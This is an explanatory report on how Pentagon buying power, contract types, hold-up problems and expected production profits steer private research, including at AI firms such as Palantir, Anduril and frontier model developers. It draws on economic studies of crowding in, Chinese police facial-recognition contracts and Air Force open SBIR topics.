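# How the Pentagon's Buying Power Shapes Which AI Capabilities Get Built

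## Where the Pentagon dominates the market for AI and where it does not

The Pentagon, formally the US Department of Defense and since September 2025 also the Department of War, buys more artificial intelligence than the rest of the US federal government. Its purchases range from chatbots for office staff to equipment that civilians would have no use for. One example is TITAN, a truck-mounted Army station that collects data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors and uses AI to help soldiers find targets for long-range weapons. In March 2024 the Army agreed to pay the software company Palantir $178.4 million for ten prototypes, choosing it over RTX, the arms maker formerly called Raytheon.

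The Pentagon is nearly the only customer for Palantir's truck that picks out artillery targets, but one of many for the skills behind it, because hospitals and banks also buy the company's data software. How far military spending can influence what AI companies build depends largely on whether the Pentagon is nearly the only buyer in a given market or one of many, and it is often both for the same supplier.

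A dual-use firm sells technology to both civilian and military customers. Examples include Palantir and the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) calls AI the "quintessential" dual-use technology and notes that it advances mostly on commercial money, whereas earlier military technologies grew out of federal funding. A firm's capability roadmap is its plan for which technical abilities to build and in what order. Firms rarely publish these plans, but they use them to decide where to assign engineers and computing power. A monopsony is a market with one buyer, and monopsony power is a buyer's ability to set terms because sellers have few other customers.

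The number of buyers in a market depends on how the market is defined. The Pentagon buys enormous amounts of fuel, but airlines and motorists buy far more, so *Defence acquisition and procurement* (Smith, 2022) treats oil as raising no special issue. For major weapons such as aircraft carriers, the government is usually the only domestic buyer. Smith adds that the government often finances the research, decides which foreign countries may buy the weapons, and helps to sell to them.

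The most useful categories for AI come from the Section 809 Panel, a commission that Congress set up to review the Pentagon's buying rules. The panel sorted purchases into goods that are readily available, readily available with customization, and defense-unique. Driessnack (2025) argues in *Defense Market(s)* that only the defense-unique group works as a monopsony, and places Palantir outside it. TITAN is hard to classify because it combines customized commercial software with a vehicle that only an army would order.

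### From requirement to contract

Military spending begins with a requirement, the buyer's written statement of what it wants. Smith finds that planners are more conservative in practice than in the textbook process, which starts from likely threats and works back to the forces needed and their cost. Officers and contractors have an interest in replacing existing types of weapon with more of the same, while a new type, such as an autonomous aircraft, has no such supporters yet. In peacetime the armed forces tend to put quality first, cost second and time third, but in combat time comes first.

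The services then turn requirements into a budget request, using a planning and budgeting system that dates from the 1960s. Work on a fiscal year's budget begins roughly two years before the year opens on October 1, a very long lead time for a company whose models go out of date within months. The President normally sends the request to Congress in the winter or spring before the year opens. Each research effort has a numbered budget line called a program element. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a collection of networks and software for directing combat, falls under program element 0604003, and Driessnack puts its budget at more than $4.5 billion.

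Congress passes a yearly authorization act that sets defense policy and recommends amounts, but the Pentagon can legally spend money only once Congress appropriates it, line by line and for a limited period. Members can raise a line, cut it or attach conditions. Congress can also provide mandatory funding outside the yearly appropriations bills, as it did in the 2025 budget reconciliation law, which included roughly $150 billion for defense.

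A contracting officer obligates the money, or legally commits it to a supplier, only after that. The officer's choice of legal instrument matters a good deal to a software company.

Standard contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which requires officers to seek full and open competition, with exceptions for urgency, national security and work only one firm can do. Competition is less common than this rule suggests. Citing Pentagon figures for 2021, Smith reports that officers opened to competition 90 percent of contracts by number but only 52 percent by value. For major weapons, the range was 15 to 40 percent. The price of a standard contract may be fixed in advance, or the government may reimburse the firm's costs and add a profit, an arrangement called cost-plus.

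Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) is a federal program of small research awards through which many new firms enter military contracting. The awards usually fund a feasibility study and then a prototype, after which any Pentagon office may buy the result without a new competition.

An other transaction is an agreement, mostly for prototypes, that is exempt from most of the standard procurement rules. The parties negotiate terms those rules would otherwise set, including who owns the resulting intellectual property. If the Pentagon held a competition at the start and the prototype works, the Pentagon can move straight to production with the same firm. The Army used an other transaction for the TITAN prototypes.

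Bowne surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms to find out which of these arrangements they would accept. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but disliked its contracting process. They wanted prompt awards, negotiable terms, and room to revise the product as they went, whereas traditional contracts had fixed requirements and rules foreign to commercial work. Bowne finished in February 2023, before the current boom in AI sales, and firms with many commercial buyers may now be less patient with the process than those respondents were.

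### What a single buyer can do to the price

The textbook account of monopsony concerns price. Suppose a buyer values one more unit of a product at V dollars and pays a price of w. When many buyers compete, they bid w up to V. A sole buyer has no rivals to bid against, and unlike a small buyer, it must offer a higher price to get more supply. It then pays that higher price on every unit, including those it could have bought for less.

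If suppliers offer a quantity q at price w, the buyer's total bill is wq, and one more unit adds w + q(dw/dq) to it. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity offered rises when the price rises by one percent. From that definition, q(dw/dq) equals w/ε. The buyer gains by purchasing more until the added cost equals the added value, so it stops where

V = w + w/ε, which rearranges to (V − w)/w = 1/ε.

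If ε = 2, the gap between value and price is half the price, so V = 1.5w and the price is two thirds of V. A buyer that values each unit at $90 pays $60.

The buyer also ends up with less. If the elasticity of supply is 2 at every price, the quantity offered rises with the square of the price, so suppliers provide only four ninths as much at $60 as they would at $90. This shortfall matters more than the discount in determining which technologies get built.

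The price depends on ε, the elasticity of supply to the Pentagon, which in turn depends on what else the suppliers could be doing. A company that can rent the same AI model to a bank will leave quickly if the Pentagon offers less than the bank does. At ε = 20, the price is about 95 percent of V, so the Pentagon's buying power barely lowers it. A firm with specialized staff and no other lawful customer may have an elasticity nearer to 0.5, at least for a while, which puts the price at one third of V. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

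### Hold-up

The formula covers products that suppliers already know how to make. In research, firms often spend the money before they bargain over price, so the buyer can force the price down once that spending can no longer be recovered. Economists call this hold-up, and it matters more to which AI capabilities get built than the kind of power the formula describes.

Suppose a firm spends $100 million of its own money developing a tool that only the Pentagon can use. The tool will cost another $20 million to deliver and is worth $200 million to the Pentagon. It is well worth building, since its value exceeds its total cost by $80 million.

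The two sides now negotiate a price. The firm has already spent the $100 million, so it does better to accept any price above $20 million than to walk away. If they split the remaining gain of $180 million evenly, the price is $110 million and the firm loses $10 million overall. If the Pentagon bargained harder, the firm would lose more. A firm that expects this never starts, and the Pentagon goes without a tool it would gladly have bought for $130 million.

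Even a seemingly fair equal split with the Pentagon is enough to stop the project. Smith traces the problem to asset specificity, meaning that a facility or body of research is useful to only one customer, which leaves buyer and seller dependent on each other. Grundman Advisory, a consultancy, found the same tension in procurement guidance from Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief buyer. A customer with market power wants prices close to marginal cost, but firms will not take on projects whose expected returns fail to cover their cost of capital.

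A firm can avoid hold-up in several ways, and the most reliable is a second market. If private customers would pay $130 million for the same tool, the firm recovers its research spending whatever the Pentagon offers, because it can sell software to both. This is the main reason to expect hold-up to be most severe for technology with no civilian use.

The Pentagon can also pay for research as it happens, usually under a cost-plus contract, so taxpayers bear the risk. They bore the loss when the Army's Future Combat Systems, a plan for networks of crewed and autonomous vehicles, collapsed in 2009. Smith records that $32 billion had been spent on it with little result. Traditional contractors are used to this arrangement, but newer firms that develop products at their own expense, hoping to sell them later, give up its protection from risk.

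The Pentagon buys every year, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation, since suppliers it squeezes will not invest again. High turnover among its officials weakens that incentive. Smith cites a finding that the Pentagon's senior politically appointed acquisition officials last eighteen months in office on average. Their promises are not worth much to a supplier if they will probably be gone before the prototype works. Congress also appropriates money year by year and can withdraw it even when an official meant to keep a promise.

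### Does the Pentagon have power over prices at all?

Economists and procurement specialists disagree about whether the Pentagon exercises monopsony power even in markets where it is plainly the only buyer.

The best statistical evidence that it does comes from *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020), which studied the wave of mergers among arms makers in the 1990s. The Pentagon had encouraged the mergers. At a 1993 dinner known in the industry as "the last supper", Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told executives to combine because budget cuts were coming. Between 1990 and 2000, the five largest contractors' share of contract spending rose from 21.7 to 31.3 percent.

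Each merger increased concentration in some product markets much more than in others, depending on how much of each product the two firms had sold beforehand. Carril and Duggan used this variation and contract records from 1985 to 2001 to isolate the effect of concentration, which clearly reduced competition. They estimate that a merger between two firms that each held 10 percent of a market would raise the share of dollars awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points, and the share in cost-plus contracts by 5 points. But costs did not rise significantly. Spending fell in the affected markets relative to others, and the costs of major weapons programs run by merged firms did not diverge from those of other programs. Carril and Duggan infer that the government's buying power kept the merged firms from exploiting their increased market power.

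The study is careful, but it reaches its conclusion by elimination. Mergers can also make production cheaper, and those savings could have let profit margins grow while prices stayed flat. The study does show fairly convincingly that having fewer sellers did not visibly raise the Pentagon's bill.

Acquisition Talk's *Does the DOD have monopsony power in defense markets?* quotes David Day, an Air Force lieutenant, who grants that the Pentagon is the only buyer of major systems but argues that it cannot act like a textbook monopsonist. A monopsonist gets a low price by choosing to buy less, and the Pentagon cannot freely choose its quantity because foreign threats and domestic politics largely determine it. It also faces a handful of sellers who team up with one another, which makes it hard for officials to find out what a product really costs to make. Day's objection challenges the formula's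 assumption that a single decision-maker chooses a single quantity from many small suppliers. Smith's description of a defense department as a set of "warring tribes" overseen by Congress also conflicts with that assumption.

The record of large programs gives Day some support. Smith recounts that by 2021 the F-35 fighter was running eight years late and $165 billion over its original cost expectations, and the Pentagon went on buying it. A buyer with full control over price would presumably have done something about this. But overruns also happen because everyone involved in a new program has an interest in optimistic estimates, and because buyers change their specifications midway.

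Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Acquisition Talk's *Has bargaining power flipped from government to contractor?* (2020) recounts that the government once had enough competing suppliers to push prices down to marginal cost, and that the industry gradually consolidated in response. The Pentagon also moved towards buying a single best system for each job, so it ran fewer contests and had no alternative supplier once it had picked a winner. On this account, the Pentagon can dictate a great deal while several firms with nowhere else to sell are competing for a program, but once it chooses one, it depends on that firm, sometimes for decades.

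That seems the most plausible reading, and it implies that prices matter less to the direction of technology than the Pentagon's power over specifications and over research spending that firms don't recover. Even when the Pentagon overpays for the fighter it chooses, it has written the requirement that every bidder designed to, and the losing firms have spent their research money trying to meet it.

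### How much of the AI business is the Pentagon's

The Pentagon almost completely dominates the federal market for AI. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) counted 1,743 federal AI contracts, of which the Pentagon held 1,319. The Pentagon's contracts accounted for $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent, of the total potential value.

Potential value is a generous measure because it includes every option officials might exercise and every order they might place. Actual obligations for AI across the government came to $7.2 billion, still more than ten times the $675 million of 2024. The Pentagon is by far the largest government buyer of AI, but total federal obligations equal only about 0.3 percent of the $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending projected for 2026, a figure quoted by Dawson and colleagues.

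Its leverage over any one company depends on how much of that company's income it provides, and here the differences are very large.

**Frontier AI companies.** In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which develop several of the most capable general models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $200 million about every 26 hours.

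The comparison slightly understates the Pentagon's importance to Anthropic when the award was new, because the company's revenue has grown so fast since. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was then $1.4 billion. Spread evenly over the agreement's two years, the full amount would have brought in $25 million a quarter, a little under 2 percent of revenue at the time and about 0.15 percent now. By either figure the Pentagon is a minor customer, and the formula would give it next to no power over price. It can apply pressure in ways that do not depend on the size of its purchases, and Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes a warning to investors about such pressure.

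**Military-technology firms.** Palantir is the best-documented case because it publishes quarterly accounts. *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $2.31 billion, of which $953 million came from the US government and $984 million from American companies. The US government's share was about 41 percent.

Palantir's revenue from the US government and its total revenue both rose 96 percent over the year, so the government's share did not change. American companies' share rose from about 34 to 43 percent, while the share from business abroad fell. These figures suggest that Palantir is not outgrowing the government.

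The Pentagon provides only part of that 41 percent. Fortune (2025) lists the FBI, the CIA, immigration authorities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention among Palantir's federal customers. In an earlier quarter, when Palantir's US government revenue was $320 million, Defense Daily's *Palantir’s Sales To DoD Up 21 Percent In Third Quarter* reported that total government revenue had grown by more than 40 percent, about twice as fast as the Pentagon's part of it. Even so, a customer in this range has influence, because a firm that could survive losing a third of its income will still go to some trouble to avoid it.

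Anduril, one of Palantir's partners on TITAN, probably depends on government far more heavily. It makes drones and other autonomous weapons, along with the software that runs them. The company is private and does not publish a breakdown of its sales, but its products go mainly to armed forces and border agencies in the United States and allied countries, so nearly all of its revenue must come from governments. The Pentagon is the largest of these customers, though foreign sales make Anduril somewhat less dependent on it.

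The old arms makers depend on defense less than their reputation suggests. Driessnack puts defense at 59 percent of revenue for RTX, which also makes engines for airliners, and at 44 percent for Boeing. These figures include sales to allied governments, so the Pentagon's own share is lower. By this measure RTX and Palantir are not very far apart, but their military products differ. RTX cannot switch a missile line to civilian work when an order falls through, and only governments can buy the missiles, whereas Palantir's engineers can adapt much of what they build for an army to suit a manufacturer.

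**Makers of offensive cyber tools.** Offensive tools are software for breaking into or disrupting other people's systems, and defensive tools are software for finding, fixing or blocking such intrusions. The two have different markets because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorization, even for a company striking back at an attacker. A bank can buy as many defensive tools as it likes, but the only sizeable lawful private demand for offensive tools comes from testers whom companies hire to break into their own networks.

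The remaining buyers are governments. In the United States these are mainly the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, and a few civilian agencies such as the CIA and the FBI. Allied governments also buy where export rules allow. No published accounts give a revenue share for this segment, partly because the work is secret and partly because large contractors such as L3Harris do much of it and do not list it separately in their accounts. Even so, the structure of this market is closer to true monopsony than that of any other in AI. A firm that develops an intrusion tool at its own expense is in almost the same position as the firm in the hold-up example, and it is legally barred from selling to anyone else who might pay.

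General AI models are harder to classify because building an offensive tool has two parts with different customers. The first is finding a flaw in a piece of software. The company that wrote the software will pay to learn of the flaw and fix it, so frontier AI companies can finance this ability entirely from commercial sales. The second is turning the flaw into a working means of entry and keeping that entry hidden on someone else's network. The Pentagon and a few other government agencies are very nearly the only customers for this second part.

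## How expected purchases direct private research

In April 2021, NASA chose SpaceX alone to continue developing a lander to carry astronauts to the Moon, under a $2.9 billion contract. Three months later Blue Origin, a losing bidder, offered to put up to $2 billion of its own money into the work if it could stay in the competition. Cioaca (2025), in *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*, attributes the offer to the billions of dollars in later purchases that the winner of the development race could expect, probably without having to compete for them.

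Firms that hope to sell to the Pentagon spend money on a capability before any contract for it exists because they expect a purchase large enough, and likely enough, to justify the expense.

### Two tools, one budget

This bet can favor one technology over another. In an invented example, a software firm can develop either of two tools, each for $20 million. One is an offensive tool that it could sell only to the Pentagon. The firm sees a 25 percent chance of winning a program with a margin (revenue less the cost of delivery) of $120 million. The other is a defensive tool for hospitals and utilities. It has a 60 percent chance of selling to 400 of them at a margin of $50,000 each, or $20 million in total.

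Offensive tool: 0.25 × $120 million − $20 million = +$10 million

Defensive tool: 0.60 × $20 million − $20 million = −$8 million

The firm builds the offensive tool, even though it will probably lose its entire $20 million. The defensive tool is more than twice as likely to find buyers, but its market is so small that even certain sales would only cover the firm's costs. The offensive tool is worth attempting if its chance of finding buyers is above one in six.

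The calculation leaves out each tool's value to anyone but the firm. Suppose the defensive tool prevented $250,000 in losses for each hospital or utility that used it, including losses to its patients or customers. The expected benefit would be $60 million, three times the cost of development, but the firm still would not build the tool. A large enough advance commitment to buy would change the firm's decision, but no single hospital could afford to make one.

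The offensive tool's advantage also depends on the Pentagon not bargaining too hard. If the Pentagon used hold-up to push the margin down from $120 million to $80 million, the firm would only break even on average. To keep firms investing, the Pentagon has to leave the successful ones a generous profit.

### Profit on production as a prize

The economist William Rogerson argues in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (1989) that the Pentagon's buying rules already create prizes for innovation, and must do so. These prizes are economic profit on production contracts, meaning returns above what the firm's capital could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

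Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition*, explain how the profit arises. Firms compete for the contract to develop a weapon, and the winner then normally receives a series of fixed-price contracts to produce it. Because the price is fixed, the firm keeps whatever it saves by cutting its costs. Officials eventually learn of the savings and offer less, but they negotiate each new contract before they know the actual costs of the previous one, so the firm continues to profit from its savings, sometimes for decades.

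When there is no competition to set the price, the Pentagon calculates a fair profit using regulations known as profit policy. Rogerson (1992) argues in *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* that this profit has several components with different economic functions. If officials paid only a contractor's costs, they would eliminate the component that rewards innovation. They would pay less for the current weapon but discourage private spending on the next one.

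The firm must also be able to lose the prize. Dominy and colleagues point out that a firm earns it one production lot at a time, so the Pentagon can still cancel the program, order fewer units or bring in a second producer if the firm performs badly. They consider the incentive weaker for satellites and other systems that the Pentagon develops and buys in small numbers under a single contract. The incentive is probably stronger for AI software bought by renewable subscription, because the Pentagon can decline to renew.

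How much research does a prize draw out? Cioaca and the economist Sharon Belenzon include a simple contest in their model of procurement. Two equally able firms compete for a prize P. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y), and its expected gain is

Px/(x + y) − x.

The firm keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when Py/(x + y)² = 1. The firms are alike, so x equals y and each spends P/4. For a prize of $120 million, each would spend $30 million. With four firms, each would spend $22.5 million, for a total of $90 million, and the three losers would account for $67.5 million of it. The Pentagon repays the winner through the price of the finished product and owes the losers nothing.

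The integrated circuit is the standard historical case. Cioaca quotes the economist David Mowery, who found that the prospect of selling components for missile guidance motivated Texas Instruments more than military research funding, most of which went to established suppliers. The company developed the circuit's basic design in pursuit of those sales.

Rogerson used stock-market data to estimate the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found them large. A rise in a company's share price when it wins a contract indicates how much profit investors expect to follow. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (*The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, 2025) applied this idea to federal research contracts won by publicly traded US companies from 1984 to 2015. They estimate that a contract's value to the winner was, on average, 19 times its maximum potential revenue.

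That average is a poor guide to the typical contract. Only 7.5 percent of firms won any of the most valuable quarter of contracts. In Cioaca's version of the analysis, the median value is 590 percent of potential revenue for larger firms and 79 percent for smaller ones. The method also needs strong assumptions, because share prices fell relative to the market after about half of the awards. The researchers assumed that an award always adds some value and used a statistical model to separate that value from the effect of the day's other news. Other assumptions gave similar results, but the evidence that a prize exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

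### How much private money research contracts attract

Public money can crowd in private research by leading companies to spend more of their own money on it, or crowd it out by displacing that spending. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, tested for crowding in by matching $4.2 trillion in federal contracts to publicly traded American companies. Their sample covers 4,520 companies from 1980 to 2015.

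Directly comparing firms with and without contracts would mislead, because agencies may favor firms that were about to change their research spending anyway. Belenzon and Cioaca therefore predicted each firm's contracts from factors the firm was unlikely to have caused, such as the gap between the budget an agency requested and what Congress gave it.

They found that a 1 percent increase in research contracts raised a company's own research spending by about 0.062 percent. The average company in the sample had $11.6 million in research contracts and spent $99.9 million of its own, so an extra $10 million in contracts raised its own spending by 10 × 0.062 × (99.9/11.6), or about $5.3 million. Their earlier working paper, Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, estimated the increase at $4.7 million.

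Contracts do not state the promise of later purchases, so the evidence for it is indirect. Among companies that won a research contract, 81 percent later received at least one production contract without competition, compared with 35 percent of other companies. Companies with above-median sales for their industry published more scientific papers after winning research contracts, while smaller companies did not. Belenzon and Cioaca expected this because a company that cannot manufacture the product gains little from a promise to buy it.

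Research contracts from the Army, Navy and Air Force increased companies' scientific publications, but contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, did not. The three services award half or more of their production money without competition, while DARPA awards almost none that way and buys few finished products. The difference in results suggests that the research money alone did not cause the increase.

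The government may still end up paying for part of this "company-funded" research. Contractors can charge some of their independent research to later government contracts as overhead, though they risk not getting those contracts. The $5.3 million is therefore probably the most that shareholders contribute.

The effect also weakened over time. The share of production money that the government awarded without competition fell from 57 percent in 1980 to 34 percent in 2020, as Congress pushed agencies to open contracts to competition and buy commercial products. Competition at the production stage lowers the price of what the government buys now, but it also reduces the reward for inventing the next product. How far this applies to AI is uncertain. A small software company can copy and deliver its own product without a factory, so large firms may have less of an advantage in AI than they had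 in aircraft.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions with different data. Lichtenberg's *The Private R&D Investment Response to Federal Design and Technical Competitions* (1988) examined 169 US contractors from 1979 to 1984. In a design competition, the Pentagon chooses mainly on technical merit, so a firm can improve its chances by doing research beforehand. Cioaca reports Lichtenberg's estimate that each additional dollar of competitive procurement raised company-funded research by 54 cents. Lichtenberg attributed this to the much larger follow-on contracts that winners could expect to receive without competition. The estimate is almost identical to Belenzon and Cioaca's, but this is partly a coincidence because Lichtenberg counted purchases of finished products as well as research, a much larger pool of spending.

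Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2021), studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 12,539 French firms. To isolate the effect of public funding, they used changes in military research budgets, reasoning that these depend more on foreign threats than on any one industry's prospects. They estimated that each euro of government-funded research led French companies to spend another 85 cents of their own on research. Data on jobs and pay suggest that the companies hired more researchers rather than only paying existing ones more.

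These estimates make a general effect fairly credible, at least for established companies in industries that governments have long funded. None of the three studies covered AI companies specifically.

### Chinese police contracts for facial recognition

The closest evidence on AI comes from China, where police agencies buy facial-recognition software from private companies. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman collected records of these contracts and of the companies' software to learn whether working for the police helped the companies develop products for other customers.

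They explain that a facial-recognition model improves with more training images, and that police cameras collect far more images of faces than most companies could. A company that works for the police may gain access to these images and can then use them, or a model trained on them, in software for shops and banks.

To test this, they measured how much video each police agency could collect with its surveillance cameras. They then compared companies' software output before and after a contract, and compared companies whose police customer had a lot of video with companies whose customer had little. Those with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software. Because all of the companies had won a contract, payment and official endorsement alone cannot easily explain this difference.

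Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman also studied government software purchases in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after political unrest in their area. Companies that won these contracts produced more software for both government and commercial customers and were more likely to export. The study detected no harm to companies without contracts. Government demand therefore seems to have expanded the winning companies' commercial work as well as their police work.

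How much of this applies to the United States depends on whether AI companies can reuse what they learn from Pentagon work. A firm that improves its image recognition on a military project might use the technique for crop monitoring or factory inspection, and its engineers keep their experience even when they cannot keep the data. But much of the Pentagon's most distinctive data is secret, and a company cannot put a classified image collection into a product for sale. The Chinese result depended on this kind of reuse, so the American effect is likely to be smaller.

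The two markets also differ in how much the needs of government and civilian customers overlap. Police forces and office building managers both need software that matches a face to a photograph. Offensive cyber tools have no comparable civilian version, and finding software flaws is the only skill behind them that carries over easily to commercial products.

The Chinese studies also do not show how police contracts affected AI as a whole, because they compare companies within facial recognition. A graduate who joined one of these companies might otherwise have worked on medical scans or translation, and the results would not reflect the effect of that choice.

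### Crowding out

A country can raise a research budget faster than it can train specialists. If the number of specialists is fixed in the short run, a new military program has to hire them away from other work. Employers compete for them by raising pay, so total research spending rises even though the amount of research does not. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 engineers paid $300,000 each, a 10 percent raise caused by military demand would increase measured research spending from $300 million to $330 million without adding any engineers.

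In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee used American wage data to show that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields tied to defense such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He estimated that studies that ignore the higher pay may overstate the effect of research funding by 30 to 50 percent. Higher pay also raises costs for companies that receive no federal money, so they may do less research.

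Moretti and colleagues' evidence on hiring counts against the strongest version of this argument. Both findings can be true if the supply of researchers responds slowly, so that pay rises first and more people enter the field over the following years. The early phase could matter a great deal for AI, because companies make important choices about their models in months and a doctorate takes years.

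Government spending can also crowd out research at rival firms. Ngo and Stanfield (2020), in *Does Government Spending Crowd Out R&D Investment?*, found that when federal spending rose, firms that depended on the government increased their research, but other firms in the same industry cut theirs by more, so research across the industry fell. They attribute this to managers' incentives to change actual spending, including research budgets, to improve reported results. The finding challenges the more optimistic studies, because a researcher who examined only the government-dependent firms would conclude that public money had increased private research.

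This objection partly applies to Belenzon and Cioaca's estimate, which measures the effect on a company that wins contracts and could be correct even if competitors were cutting back. But Moretti and colleagues also found crowding in for entire industries, and the Chinese companies without police contracts did not lose out. On balance, the evidence favors crowding in, but the size of the effect is much less certain for an economy than for the winning company.

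### The amount of research and its direction

Most of these studies measure how much research companies do, so they could miss a change in what companies build. In the two-tool example, the firm spends $20 million either way if it would otherwise build the defensive tool at a loss. An expected Pentagon purchase would then change which tool the firm builds but not its total research spending, so a study of research budgets would find no effect.

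The direction of research is hard to measure because companies report research spending as a single figure, which does not separate work on intrusion from work on protection. Patents are classified by technical category, but software companies leave much of their work unpatented, and secret programs do not appear in the public record. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, from Microeconomic Insights, describes an Air Force experiment in letting firms choose their own topics, one of the few that varied how the military specified what it wanted.

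Belenzon and Cioaca designed their study mainly for other purposes, but it contains some evidence that government contracts affect the direction of private research. At the end of the Cold War, the government moved research contracts between industries for political reasons. Cioaca reports a comparison of 111 companies that already held research contracts, in industries where this funding jumped, with 1,284 companies that did not. Total research spending did not change. The contract holders published more papers and employed more well-known scientists, but did not obtain more patents. One explanation Cioaca considers is that companies moved money from product development to science within the same budget.

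That shift was towards more fundamental work, but a June 2026 study of German firms found that public purchases were associated with a shift in the opposite direction. In *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth*, Arrieta Vidal and Zavala combined an annual survey of innovation at 23,547 firms with German public contract awards from 2009 to 2023. They counted the awards in each of 21 industries every year and checked whether the same firm behaved differently when its industry sold more to public buyers.

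In Arrieta Vidal and Zavala's study, about 16 percent of firms in a typical year introduced a product new to their market. A one-standard-deviation rise in the study's measure of public contracts was associated with a fall of 0.70 percentage points in that share and a rise of 1.3 points in the share of revenue from existing products. Firms did not do less innovative work overall, so Arrieta Vidal and Zavala describe the change as one of composition.

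They suggest that contract terms are responsible. Public buyers ask for certified products that fit their existing systems and arrive on schedule, and proven products meet those terms more easily than new ones. The pattern was absent in construction contracts, where the buyer orders a particular structure, which gives their explanation some support.

The finding is weaker than the ones on crowding in. It is an association between conditions in an industry and the behavior of its firms, and the survey does not identify which firms won contracts. Something else could have made an industry both more reliant on public buyers and less inventive. The estimate for new products is also only marginally significant. Arrieta Vidal and Zavala note that contracts for defense platforms involve different firms from the markets they study, so the result is more relevant to the Pentagon's purchases of ordinary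 office software than to its search for new weapons.

Other work suggests that the terms of a purchase influence what firms invent. Arrieta Vidal and Zavala cite historical research by Clemens and Rogers, who found that fixed-price contracts led inventors to focus on cutting costs, while contracts that emphasized quality led them to focus on the features the buyer wanted. Cioaca summarizes a study of US states by Slavtchev and Wiederhold, who estimated that each dollar of government purchases moved from low-technology to high-technology industries, without an increase in total spending, brought in another 21 cents of private research.

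The history of the laser shows the same process over a longer period. *Buyers of First Resort* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2022) recounts that three military research offices funded rival teams, and that a military contractor, Hughes Research Laboratories, demonstrated the first laser in 1960. The Pentagon accounted for 63.4 percent of the laser market in 1969. When growth in military purchases slowed in the early 1970s, companies redirected their research to civilian uses that promised quicker returns, and lasers for cutting, welding and communications followed. Companies thus directed their research towards the customers they expected, first the Pentagon and later civilian buyers. This history has no comparison group, however, so it cannot establish how lasers would have developed without the military.

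## What changes when firms, not the buyer, propose the technology

A firm that spends its own money hoping for a Pentagon purchase rarely has to guess what officials want, because they have written it down in a requirement. This makes the investment less risky, but it also confines the firm's research to products that someone in the Pentagon has already thought of.

The best evidence on what happens when firms, not officials, propose the technology comes from the Air Force. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares competitions in which officials described the product with competitions from the same period in which firms proposed it. The paper begins with a complaint from Doug Beck, who in 2024 ran the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Beck said the requirements process reminded him of a saying attributed to Henry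 Ford, that customers, if asked, would have wanted "faster horses".

### How a topic narrows the search

The Air Force's SBIR program shows the problem on a small scale. Traditionally an official, usually at the Air Force Research Laboratory, writes a "topic," a short description of a product the service needs, and firms compete to supply it. One conventional topic was for a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft, and another was for a sensor to detect cyber intrusions in the computer that controls a jet engine. An engineer with a better way to protect the aircraft's radios could not enter it in the engine competition, and the Air Force might never hear of it unless an official happened to write a topic about radios.

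A small company can adapt to this system by employing people to read every round of topics and write proposals for as many as it can plausibly serve, and it can live on the awards without ever selling a product. Critics call such companies "SBIR mills". Howell and colleagues found signs of this in the award records. In the mid-1990s, about 35 percent of the Pentagon's money for first-stage SBIR awards went to firms that had won none from it in the previous three years, close to the 39 percent at the Department of Energy. The Pentagon's figure fell to between 20 and 25 percent during the 2010s, while Energy's was roughly 50 percent in 2019. One likely reason is that the Pentagon offers so many similar research contracts that a small firm can stay in business on them alone.

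The largest arms makers also seem to have turned inward. In 1976, patents from the firms that now make up the biggest contractors drew 17 percent more citations from outside that group than the average patent in the same field and year. By 2019 they drew 60 percent fewer. Mergers and cuts to research budgets could explain much of the decline, so we can't conclude from it that requirements were the cause.

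In May 2018 the Air Force began running a competition that did not specify a technology, alongside its conventional one. AFWERX, its office for working with start-ups and other commercial firms, included a single open topic in each round. The announcement asked for ideas that might fall outside the Air Force's current fields of interest. Firms typically took something they were already developing for civilian customers and tried to show that some part of the Air Force would want it. In the second round of 2019, firms could choose between the open topic and 61 conventional ones.

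An open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work leading to a written report, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a conventional topic. Open awards were easier to win. The average open topic drew 275 applicants and had 147 winners, while the average conventional topic drew 14 and had two or three. Winners of either type of award could then compete for a second-stage award of $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype.

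### Why the cutoff identifies cause

Simply comparing winners with losers would mislead here too, because evaluators pick the stronger firms. The scoring system makes it possible to avoid this problem. Several Air Force evaluators independently score each proposal for its technology, team and commercial prospects. Officials add up the scores and fund proposals in order, starting with the highest score, until the topic's money runs out.

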